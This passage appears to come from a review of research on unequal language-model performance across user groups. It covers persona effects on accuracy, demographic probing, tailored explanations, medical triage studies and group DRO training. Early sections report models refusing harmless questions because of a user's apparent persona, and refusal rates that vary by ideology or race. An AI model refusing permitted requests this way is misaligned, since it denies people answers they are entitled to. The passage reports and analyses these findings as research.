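|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 87.6 | 60.0 | 40.2 | 18.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 92.8 | 92.3 | 53.2 | 44.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 89.1 | 88.3 | 49.4 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 93.3 | 93.3 | 45.1 | 41.8 |

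The large loss on general knowledge disappeared in the newer models, but smaller losses on the biomedical questions remained. The researchers examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something that it had answered without the description. In another 65, it refused a harmless question because of the user's apparent character. For example, when a "skilled safecracker" asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model refused to help with illegal activities.

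Akpinar and colleagues also varied the user's apparent reading level, which is closer to the education test. When the user seemed to read at the lowest level, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, fell from 54.7% to 48.5%, but its accuracy on the other four question sets did not change significantly. Describing the user as credulous reduced its accuracy on SimpleQA's factual questions from 31.5% to 14.5%. Describing the user as sceptical reduced it almost as much, to 16.0%, so the model was not simply giving worse answers to people who seemed less capable.

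Recent models can still lose accuracy when they receive a user profile. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports drops of up to 4.3% on tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge for GPT-5.4 mini (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both 2025). These drops are relative to answers given without a profile, so it is an open question whether the strongest current models still answer less educated foreign users less accurately.

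Refusals also depend on the user's apparent identity in some later models. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B (2024) refused the same political questions 1.6 times as often when a biography suggested conservative views as when it suggested liberal ones. Its refusal rate differed by 13 percentage points between ideologies and by 17 between racial groups. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examined refusals of acceptable requests under prompts with different personas. The choice of model had the largest effect, followed by the task and then the persona. Newer model families mostly refused less, though newer Gemma versions refused more.

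### Whether different cues measure the same thing

To test how a model treats Black users, a tester might signal the user's race with a name, a dialect or an explicit label, and assume that all three measure the same thing. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, here how a model's answers depend on the user's group.

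They gave Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B (2024) and GPT-5.2 (2025) requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The prompts signalled Black and White users through first names, explicit labels or earlier conversations with real users. For Black users, the researchers also rewrote the request in African-American English. The models had to answer yes or no, or name a salary. For each request q and cue c, the shift is

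d_c(q) = average answer to q with cue c − average answer to q with no cue

For example, if a model advises seeing a doctor in 70% of runs without a cue and 80% with a Black-sounding name, the shift is +10 percentage points.

The test has convergent validity if the effects of different cues for the same group are strongly correlated across requests. The correlation was about 0.99 among names from three separate lists and about 0.84 between names and explicit labels, but only 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. A result obtained with dialect may therefore not hold for names.

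Discriminant validity requires the same kind of cue to have different effects for different groups. Here the shifts depended more on how a prompt signalled race than on which race it signalled. Shifts for Black and White users under the same kind of cue correlated at about 0.98, while shifts for one group under different kinds of cue correlated at about 0.66.

A correlation near 1 does not rule out unequal treatment, because correlation ignores constant differences. If every salary recommendation were $5,000 lower for Black users, the correlation could still be perfect. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average outcomes. Names and earlier conversations produced little or no average difference between Black and White users, but dialect and explicit labels often produced larger differences. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and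 others to less favourable ones.

One reason is that some cues are very weak. When asked to guess the user's race, Llama 3.1 8B identified Black users 99.4% of the time from explicit labels, about 15% from dialect, 5% to 12% from names, and less than 2% from earlier conversations. A test with names might find no gap because the model rarely associated the names with Black users. Cues also change other features of the text. Earlier conversations raised the prompt's reading level by about five school grades, and reading level itself affected the answers.

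### What remains of the education finding

This critique raises the question of whether the results of Poole-Dayan and colleagues depend on the particular biographies. They used several sets of biographies, so their own figures allow a partial check. The critique does not refute their findings, because it covers race and gender, not education or nationality, and does not score answers as right or wrong.

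Claude 3 Opus scored 95.6% on SciQ without a user biography, and lower with each of six biographies of less educated users. The three biographies of Americans, which came from two different sets, gave scores of 91.6%, 91.7% and 92.3%. The three biographies of Iranians gave 69.3%, 79.8% and 80.1%, so the size of the loss was not consistent for Iranians.

The results for the other two models are less stable. Llama 3 scored 67.4% on SciQ with the matched set's biography of a highly educated American, but about 90% with two biographies based on real American doctoral students. GPT-4 lost 2 to 3 points on SciQ with six biographies of less educated users, but at most one point with the matched biographies. Some other feature of those six biographies may have caused the larger loss.

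The best-supported result is that Claude 3 Opus answered less accurately and refused more often when a biography described a less educated foreign user. The study used only biographies to indicate who was asking, so it is uncertain whether a name, a dialect or months of stored conversations would have the same effect.

### Explanations for Indian and American students

A chatbot's explanation can be correct but too simple or too hard for the person asking. To study this, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-32B (all 2024) and GPT-OSS-20B (2025) explain mathematics and science problems to 200 invented students, 100 from India and 100 from the United States. Each student's profile combined traits such as income, disability, gender and type of college, plus caste and language of schooling for India and race for the United States.

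Each explanation was scored with three readability formulas, which use word and sentence length to estimate the school grade needed to follow a text. Income had the most consistent effect, appearing in all four models. On problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o mini wrote at grade 11.1 for high-income Indian students and 10.7 for low-income ones. For American students, it averaged grade 11.6 for those without a disability and 10.7 for those with one. GPT-OSS-20B, however, tended to write slightly more complex explanations for disabled Indian students. Caste and race had no significant effect in most comparisons after a correction for multiple testing.

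The gap widened when a student's profile combined several disadvantages. GPT-4o mini wrote at a grade level of 11.3 for high-income students at India's most selective engineering institutes and 10.1 for low-income students at state colleges. Gupta and colleagues report a gap of up to 2.55 grades between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles, though chance may have inflated this figure because it is the largest of many comparisons.

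The study calls the simpler explanations lower in quality, but its measurements show only that they were easier to read. In one published example, Qwen2.5-32B explained the same circuit problem at a reading grade level of 18.7 to a wealthy student at an elite institute and 8.4 to a poor, disabled student at a state college. Both explanations wrongly subtract 100 volts from 200 to find the voltage across a capacitor. The circuit uses alternating current, so the answer is √(200² − 100²) ≈ 173 volts. A readability formula cannot detect this mistake or measure which explanation would have taught the student more.

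The prompts also told the models to tailor their explanations to the profile, which contained no information about what the student knew. A model could only follow that instruction by guessing from traits such as income and disability. The study is therefore good evidence of what models guess when asked to adapt, but weaker evidence of what they do when a profile is merely present.

### Adapting to a user or serving them worse

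For a factual question, it is fairly clear when adapting to the user becomes answering worse. Akpinar and colleagues argue that a model may adjust its wording and level of detail to the user but should keep the facts the same. By this standard, Claude's refusals to answer less educated foreign users and its wrong answers were both losses of quality. Measuring only accuracy can miss other losses. When Alexei asked what a diagram with rectangles of different heights is called, Claude correctly answered that it was a bar graph but imitated his broken English.

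Explanations are harder to judge because the right level depends on the learner. Simple language helps someone who asks for it or has shown that they need it, but it can hold back a student who already knows the basics and gets it only because they are poor. Gupta and colleagues argue that models should adapt to what students know instead of who they are, and suggest letting students choose among several levels of difficulty.

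Personalised advice should differ between users, and in medicine a trait such as pregnancy can change the correct answer. But a model can also tailor its advice too narrowly. Wang and colleagues compiled lists of options that would be useful to particular users, then counted how many the models mentioned. GPT-5.4 (2026) mentioned 87% of the useful options without a user profile, but only 34% with one. Across the models, the omissions varied with traits such as gender, age and physical health. The study had judged the omitted options useful to that same user, though a shorter list may be easier to use. A language model made these judgements, and human reviewers agreed with it in about 84% of the cases they checked. Users may find these omissions harder to notice than an overly simple explanation, because they don't see what the model left out.

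## When does a gap become a critical failure?

A gap between groups becomes a critical failure when the extra errors do severe or irreversible harm. A wrong answer to a trivia question does little harm, but a patient who is told to wait in an emergency can die. Most of the evidence concerns medical triage, which is deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Undertriage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and overtriage means recommending more.

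A model may underestimate the urgency of the same emergency more often in some groups of patients than in others, which is a group gap. It may also miss an unusual kind of emergency in every group. A missed emergency therefore does not show that there is a group gap, and a model that treats all groups equally may still miss unusual emergencies.

### Expected harm

For each group g, let n_g be the number of critical cases, m_g the share of them that the model misses, and c_g the average cost of a miss. Then

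expected harm = n₁ · m₁ · c₁ + n₂ · m₂ · c₂ + … + n_G · m_G · c_G

Suppose that 10,000 people with emergencies consult a model, and that 1,000 of them belong to a group it serves badly.

| Group | Emergencies | Miss rate | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Larger | 9,000 | 5% | 450 |
| Both | 10,000 | 6.5% | 650 |

The average miss rate of 6.5% is close to the larger group's, but an emergency in the smaller group is four times as likely to be missed. If every miss does the same harm, the smaller group suffers 31% of the harm with 10% of the emergencies. If its members live far from a hospital, so that each miss does twice as much harm, their share rises to 47%.

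Reducing total harm and helping the worst-served group can require different improvements. Cutting the larger group's miss rate from 5% to 3% would prevent 180 misses, while cutting the smaller group's from 20% to 5% would prevent 150. A developer choosing between them would pick the first to minimize total harm and the second to improve worst-group performance.

We can learn almost nothing about either from overall accuracy. If the 10,000 emergencies arrive among a million messages, and the model misses 1,000 of them but handles all the other messages correctly, its accuracy is 99.9%. It would still be 99% if the model missed every emergency.

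The formula leaves out false alarms, so a model that sent everyone to hospital would have an expected harm of zero. A full calculation adds the number of false alarms multiplied by the harm each one causes, which includes wasted visits and longer waits for people who are seriously ill.

### From a wrong answer to harm

A wrong answer does harm only if the patient acts on it and nobody corrects it in time. Confident wording makes correction less likely. Suppose patients get a second opinion after half of the wrong answers that sound hesitant but only a tenth of those that sound certain, and that the second opinion is always right. Of the smaller group's 200 missed emergencies, 100 then go uncorrected if the model sounds hesitant and 180 if it sounds certain. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that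 patients act on medical advice from language models whatever its quality, which gives some support to the assumption that many people do not question such advice.

Many users also can't check a model's answers. A programmer can run the code a model writes, and a doctor can compare its advice with the blood results, but a patient usually asks because they don't know the answer. People in badly served groups may have fewer alternatives too. *HealMed* found that poor medical answers were common in Zulu, and a Zulu speaker who gets one may struggle to find another source in that language.

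Second opinions catch fewer mistakes when everyone uses the same model. If two advisers each miss 20% of a group's emergencies, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If both advisers are apps built on the same model, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the share missed by both can approach 20%. Switching to another company's model helps only if that model has different weaknesses.

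### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it from 9 to 11 January, when it ran on GPT-5 mini (2025) in reasoning mode. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. Each of the 60 versions had 16 variants, which covered every combination of the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's sex, and the presence or absence of two remarks. One remark mentioned a barrier to care, such as lack of insurance, and the other gave an opinion about the illness, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious.

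The chatbot had to choose one of four urgency levels. Three doctors independently set the correct level and agreed closely. The table covers the half of the cases for which they accepted only one level.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2 |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0 |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9 |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4 |

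The chatbot's errors on the mildest cases all overstated the urgency, mostly by one level, and it sent none of those patients to an emergency department. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

That 52% comes from only two scenarios. The chatbot made 28 undertriage errors in 32 responses about a worsening asthma attack, and five in 32 responses about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), it made no undertriage errors in 128 responses. Pooling the two tests would lower the undertriage rate to 33 out of 192, or 17%. The researchers chose the mix of cases, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

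The study is therefore evidence of failure on unusual cases, specifically emergencies where the danger lies in how the illness is progressing. In one asthma response, the chatbot described the raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but its explanations then played down the danger, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It seems to have had the relevant information but given it too little weight, although a model's explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached an answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that training data contain too few cases at the extremes of urgency. That would fit the pattern of errors, but they did not test it.

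Irrelevant details also affected the advice. In borderline cases, for which the doctors accepted two neighbouring levels, the remark about the illness raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all of these were still acceptable. More seriously, the banner that directs users to a suicide crisis line appeared inconsistently. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none of 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger. Only four of 14 versions of such cases triggered the banner.

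### An uncertain difference by race

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex. The undertriage rate was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, which matches 19 and 16 errors in 112 responses each. The data are compatible with a true difference between about −8 and +14 percentage points. Per 1,000 patients in each group who need urgent or emergency care, that means between about 80 fewer and 140 more Black patients undertriaged than white patients.

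The study was too small to reliably detect a true difference of 2.7 points, which would take about 2,800 responses per group if the responses were independent. When the ketoacidosis case included blood results, the chatbot undertriaged four of the eight versions with a Black patient and one of the eight with a white patient. Chance could explain even this split, since five errors would divide at least this unevenly about 28% of the time if race made no difference.

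The paper describes ChatGPT Health as showing resistance to demographic biases, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. The figures are consistent with a large gap between groups, though they do not establish that one exists.

### Replies from OpenAI and other researchers

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reports that the company also said it intends the tool for continuing conversations in which users ask follow-up questions and add context. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would give less complete information than their clinicians did, so the tool is unlikely to perform better with them. Follow-up questions could recover some missing information, but they are a weaker defence in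 the ketoacidosis case with blood results, where the message already contained the findings needed to recognise the emergency.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the result depended on the form of the question. The original prompt required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions. They ran one variant of each of the 60 cases through six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro (all 2026) and Gemini 3 Flash (2025). They also had the cases rewritten in a patient's voice with the same facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites.

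| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | All 60 cases (% acceptable) | Four emergency cases (% undertriaged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original instructions | 81.8 | 16.7 |
| Original | Free text | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84.4 | 20.8 |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7 | 50.0 |

Average accuracy changed by less than six points, but undertriage of the emergencies was three times as high in the worst format as in the best. Much of that difference seems to come from scoring. When the cases gave only symptoms, the free-text answers typically told patients to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis, they typically told patients to go to the emergency department if a home test was high or they could not do one. Two language models converted each answer to one of the four levels, and when they scored a patient-voice emergency too low, they always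 chose "within 24–48 hours". The scale has no level for conditional advice, which appeared in 60% of the free-text answers to these rewrites.

The format may also have changed the advice itself, since the models produced a new answer for each format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate the two effects. They also withdrew an earlier claim that natural, patient-style messages improve triage. Such messages had raised accuracy by 6.4 points in their first study, which used 17 scenarios of their own, but in the larger test free-text answers to patient-style messages were slightly worse.

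This critique weakens the 52% figure but does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The researchers did not test that product, and they used only the variants in which the patient was a white man and the case included neither of the two remarks. ChatGPT Health had undertriaged only one of the same four emergency variants, so comparing 17% with 52% overstates the disagreement. Other variants may be harder. When the researchers ran all 16 variants of the symptom-only cases, GPT-5.2 (2025) recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so for only seven of the asthma variants and nine of the ketoacidosis ones.

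The asthma case with only symptoms was difficult in every format. The six models undertriaged it in 8 of 12 runs with the original prompt, and in all 12 with free text in the patient's wording. The models could share a weakness, in which case a second chatbot would be a poor safeguard, or the official answer could be too strict. The three doctors in the original study agreed that both versions of the asthma case required an emergency department, but the doctor who reviewed the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that either did. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, so most of the headline figure depends on this disagreement. The other five errors, all on ketoacidosis, do not depend on it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that all six models sent the ketoacidosis patient with blood results to the emergency department in every format.

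They call for tests in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted replies. Such tests would address OpenAI's objection and show whether a model asks for the fact that reveals an emergency.

### Changes in advice with the patient's identity

Omar and colleagues (2025) looked for group gaps on a much larger scale. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each with 32 patient backgrounds while keeping the clinical details the same, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and advised no further testing more often for low-income patients. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, labelling a patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ led to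 more recommendations for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. These patterns appeared in all nine models.

The comparison was between backgrounds, not kinds of illness, so it is evidence of a group gap in treatment but not of failure on unusual cases. A difference in treatment can also either help or harm a patient. Sending a patient to urgent care sooner is useful in a real emergency, but an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks. Estimating the expected harm from these differences would require knowing which recommendations were wrong and how much harm each error caused.

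The absence of a significant race effect in ChatGPT Health does not contradict this finding. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the newer product may have safeguards against such bias, but their study also had far fewer cases, which made any bias harder to detect. The nine models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of their gaps can't be used to estimate the gaps in current systems.

*Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) examined both unfamiliar data and patient identity. The identity test gave hospital cases 12 combinations of sex and race and had models assign a level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. For identical clinical details, GPT-4o mini (2024) gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05. It rated white men, a group that is usually well served, as less urgent, so a test that looked only for familiar disparities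 could have missed the bias. The difference between the two groups shrank from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level when the model reasoned step by step, and the reasoning model o3-mini (2025) showed no significant differences.

To test performance on unfamiliar data, Lee and colleagues took examples from Korean patients at one hospital and test cases from patients at another. GPT-4o (2024) chose the level that experts had assigned in 52.0% of cases without examples and 71.8% when the prompt included 40 similar past cases. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, reached 47.2%. On a second dataset, from the United States, with examples from 2014 to 2016 and test patients from 2017 to 2019, GPT-4o scored 67.8% with similar past cases.

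Lee and colleagues conclude that language models are more robust than older methods. In their results, language models were more accurate after the shift, but they report no score on patients from the original hospital or years, so the loss caused by the shift is unknown. They also included incomplete records in the test but did not report a separate score for those records.

In the American records, GPT-4o also assigned the most urgent level less often than nurses had. Some of the difference may reflect errors in the nurses' initial judgements, but the pattern resembles ChatGPT Health's tendency to avoid the extremes. The study reports both a gap between groups and a possible failure on the rarest, most urgent cases, but it measured them separately, so it does not show that any group's emergencies were more likely to be missed.

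### Gender, tone and the comparison with doctors

A change in a model's recommendation is easier to interpret if doctors have read the same altered text. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Sense and Sensitivity*, using online health questions, fictional cancer cases and medical teaching cases. They changed or removed the patient's gender, or rewrote the message in a hesitant style or an emotional, colloquial one. Before making the gender changes, they removed cases with gender-related medical details. Ten physicians and five models then answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, and needed a resource such as a test or referral.

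On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority answer 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). The emotional style lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's (2024) by 16. The rewriting may have caused these drops by changing the medical content, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer had stayed the same. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of alteration.

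| Rater | Manage at home | See a clinician | Use a resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B (2025) | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B (2025) | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The physicians look stable partly because the researchers removed cases in which most of them changed their minds. The table is therefore better evidence that models changed their advice without good reason than that doctors never do. Some losses are large, but MedGemma lost little, so this sensitivity is not inevitable. Stability does not make MedGemma a good model, however, since it was among the less accurate models on the original cases.

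The tone results show both a gap between groups, defined here by writing style, and a failure on less usual wording. The gender results show instability but not which gender received worse advice, because the accuracy figures combine changes in both directions. Most models erred towards unnecessary care, and the altered text often strengthened that tendency. Many of these errors would waste appointments and tests without delaying treatment. Qwen2.5-32B was a more worrying exception, because some alterations led it to make substantially more harmful errors on the question of managing at home. None of the five models is current, and a language model wrote the altered messages, so neither the models nor the wording fully represents present-day use.

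*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's forerunner, reached a similar conclusion with older models. It compared GPT-4 (2023), two Llama 3 models (2024) and the medical model Palmyra-Med with 36 medical students. The models' advice was more sensitive to gender and style than the students' advice, and the models recommended managing at home much less often. The students were more affected when a language model had turned the cases into conversations or summaries, which led them to recommend fewer resources and more self-care. A summary may leave out or play down a warning sign, so a doctor who reads only the summary can't be relied on to catch the error.

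### When real people describe their symptoms

In all these tests, the researchers supplied the description of the illness. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) instead ran a study with members of the public. As Ranji describes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, the study gave adults common medical scenarios and asked them to decide whether and where to seek care. It randomly assigned them to use either a language model or whatever other sources they would normally consult.

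Given the scenarios directly, the models produced accurate diagnoses and triage advice, but accuracy fell sharply when participants supplied the information. Some participants left out details or misunderstood the reply. The models sometimes fixed on a single term or responded inconsistently to similar symptoms. Good advice can therefore fail at several points. If a model is right 90% of the time with full information, 70% of users mention the essential details, and 80% of those who get correct advice follow it, the proportion who end up doing the right thing is

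0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 50%

assuming that missing details always lead to wrong advice.

The study by Bean and colleagues shows a failure under a distribution shift, from tidy case descriptions to what people actually type. It does not show a gap between groups, because it compared sources of advice rather than kinds of people. But the same mechanism could produce one. If only half the users in some group mentioned the essential details, perhaps because they were writing in a second language, their figure in the example would fall to 36%. A paired prompt test would not detect this, because it gives the model the same details for everyone.

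The participants were also acting out scenarios, and people who are actually ill may describe their symptoms better or worse. Ranji, who directs a centre for research on diagnosis, concludes from this study and the ChatGPT Health study that patients should not yet use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. He cites a figure that 16% of American adults already consult a chatbot about their health at least once a month.

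### Ranking applications by severity

A performance gap does more harm in some applications than in others, so an average across applications can mislead. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui et al., 2025) sorts nine applications into three tiers. The severe tier, with a weight of 3, contains medical decisions, legal judgment, recruitment and mental health. Education, recommendations and translation have a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots a weight of 1.

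Each model gets a fairness score s between 0 and 1 on each of 12 datasets. Most of the scores measure how little the results change with a person's identity, though one medical dataset tests misleading cues that have nothing to do with groups. With w as the weight of a dataset's tier, the overall score is

HALF = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₂s₁₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₂)

The table shows the five largest of the eight models, all 2025 versions. The tier averages and the plain average are calculated from the published scores for each dataset.

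| Model | Severe | Moderate | Mild | Plain average | HALF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| o4-mini | 64.3 | 48.3 | 45.0 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59.0 | 59.7 | 48.7 | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.8 | 58.3 | 52.7 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 60.7 | 47.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 |

Mekky and colleagues report that weighting changes the ranking substantially, with GPT-4.1 dropping from second place to fourth. That claim depends on unweighted scores of 76.3 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.3 for GPT-4.1, which do not match the plain averages of the published dataset scores. With the plain averages, weighting only swaps o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini among these five models, and GPT-4.1 is fifth with or without weighting.

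Severity makes a bigger difference when the tiers are considered separately. Claude Sonnet 4 has the best overall score, but o4-mini is best in the severe tier and worst of the five models in the other two tiers. GPT-4.1 does well on moderate applications and badly on severe ones, scoring only 0.10 on one of the mental health datasets. A hospital choosing a model would learn more from the medical scores than from any average that includes film recommendations.

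The weights are also a judgement, as Mekky and colleagues acknowledge. Few people would consider a missed emergency only three times as bad as a biased news summary, and the weights don't account for how many people each application affects. Like other measures of equality, the scores can favour poor models. On the legal dataset, three small Llama models (2024) had the best fairness scores, between 0.75 and 0.78, but performed worst at the task. An expected harm calculation would count their errors even if they affected every group equally.

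## Can training raise the performance of the worst-served group?

Changing the training method can raise worst-group accuracy by ten points or more in small classifiers of text and images. The gain is most reliable when developers know the relevant groups beforehand and have labelled examples from each, but the change usually lowers average accuracy somewhat. There is much less evidence on chatbots, and it mostly concerns matching people's opinions, not giving them correct answers.

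### Minimising the worst group's loss

Average-loss training can settle on a misleading cue because a small group hardly affects the average. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of the worst group instead. Let L_g(θ) be the mean loss of a model with parameters θ on the training examples of group g. Group DRO looks for the parameters that achieve

min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

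The inner maximum is the loss of the worst-performing group under the current parameters. The outer minimization finds the parameters that make this loss as small as possible. In the earlier example, the model that used the cue had an error rate of 5% on average but 100% in the small group, while the model that used the real evidence had 15% in both groups. Average-loss training favors the first model, while group DRO favors the second.

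Sagawa and colleagues, whose version of group DRO is the basis for much later work, start from a broader aim. They want a model that does well on every possible mixture of the groups, since nobody knows what the proportions will be in use. If group g has share q_g in a mixture, the loss on that mixture is

q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + q_G L_G

The mixture of groups with the highest loss is always a single group, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. For example, if two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, a mixture in which the second group has share q has a loss of 0.2 + 0.8q, which is highest when q = 1. A model's loss on any mixture is therefore no higher than its loss on its worst group.

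One could also train a model for all distributions within some distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues avoid this because such a set can include implausible distributions, and training for them makes the model too conservative.

### How the weights move

Putting all the weight on the current worst group at every step can make training unstable. The algorithm therefore gives each group a weight and changes the weights gradually. At each step, it multiplies a group's weight by an exponential of its loss, then rescales the weights to sum to 1:

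new q_g = q_g · exp(η L_g) / [ q₁ · exp(η L₁) + … + q_G · exp(η L_G) ]

The step size η controls how fast the weights move. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss. Take two groups with equal weights, losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and a step size of 0.5. Before rescaling, the weights are

0.5 × e^0.1 ≈ 0.553 and 0.5 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.824

Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.377, gives about 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would reach 0.88 after five steps. But the extra weight should reduce that group's loss during training, which slows the change. The published algorithm estimates the losses from small random batches of examples, so it doesn't have to process the whole dataset at each step.

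Training takes less than 5% longer than average-loss training for the same number of passes through the data. It requires a group label for every training example, but using the finished model does not require knowing which group a user belongs to.

### Why group DRO needs regularisation

Group DRO has almost nothing to improve once a model fits its training examples nearly perfectly. When Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO to train BERT (2018) for 20 passes over the MultiNLI sentence pairs, accuracy in the worst group was 99.0% on the training data but 66.4% on the test data. Average-loss training reached 65.7% on the same test measure.

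Regularisation limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Its simplest form is early stopping, which ends training after a few passes. The table compares the two methods with early stopping.

| Method | Training, average (% right) | Training, worst group (% right) | Test, average (% right) | Test, worst group (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 91.5 | 78.6 | 82.8 | 66.0 |
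| Group DRO | 86.1 | 83.3 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Neither model fits all the training data, so each method trades errors in one group against errors in another. Group DRO makes more errors overall but fewer in the worst group. The 11.7-point gain is large, but the smallest group makes up only 0.7% of the training pairs. If the smallest group is the worst one for both models, group DRO makes fewer total errors only when that group exceeds about 11% of inputs. Below that share, the case for group DRO depends on whether errors in the worst group matter more than errors elsewhere.

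Another form of regularisation penalises large parameter values. On CelebA, where a model must recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, a strong penalty combined with group DRO gave 86.7% worst-group accuracy. With average-loss training, the same penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 37.8%, so regularisation alone can harm the worst group. The penalty did not help BERT on the sentence pairs, so a technique that works on images may not work on text.

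Small groups also tend to have larger generalisation gaps. In the bird photographs, where the background is the misleading cue, group DRO with a strong penalty lost 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an allowance to each group's loss before choosing the worst:

adjusted loss = L_g + C / √n_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. In the bird experiment, C = 2 worked best, which makes the allowance 0.27 for the smallest group (56 examples) and 0.03 for the largest (3,498). The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

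### Balancing the groups

A simpler approach is to fix the weights in advance. The developer weights each example by one divided by its group's share of the data. Alternatively, the training program can choose a group at random, with equal probability for each, and then pick an example from it. Both methods give every group the same total influence on training.

Sagawa and colleagues compared balanced sampling with group DRO, using early stopping and a wider search for good settings than in the previous experiment. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

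| Dataset | Average-loss training (%) | Balanced sampling (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs (Waterbirds) | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Celebrity photographs (CelebA) | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Balancing produced most of the gain on the images but none of it on the text. In MultiNLI, balanced sampling gives an example from the smallest group about 44 times the weight of one from the largest. Sagawa and colleagues think this overemphasised the rare group at the expense of others. Fixed weights depend only on group size, so they don't account for how hard each group is to learn.

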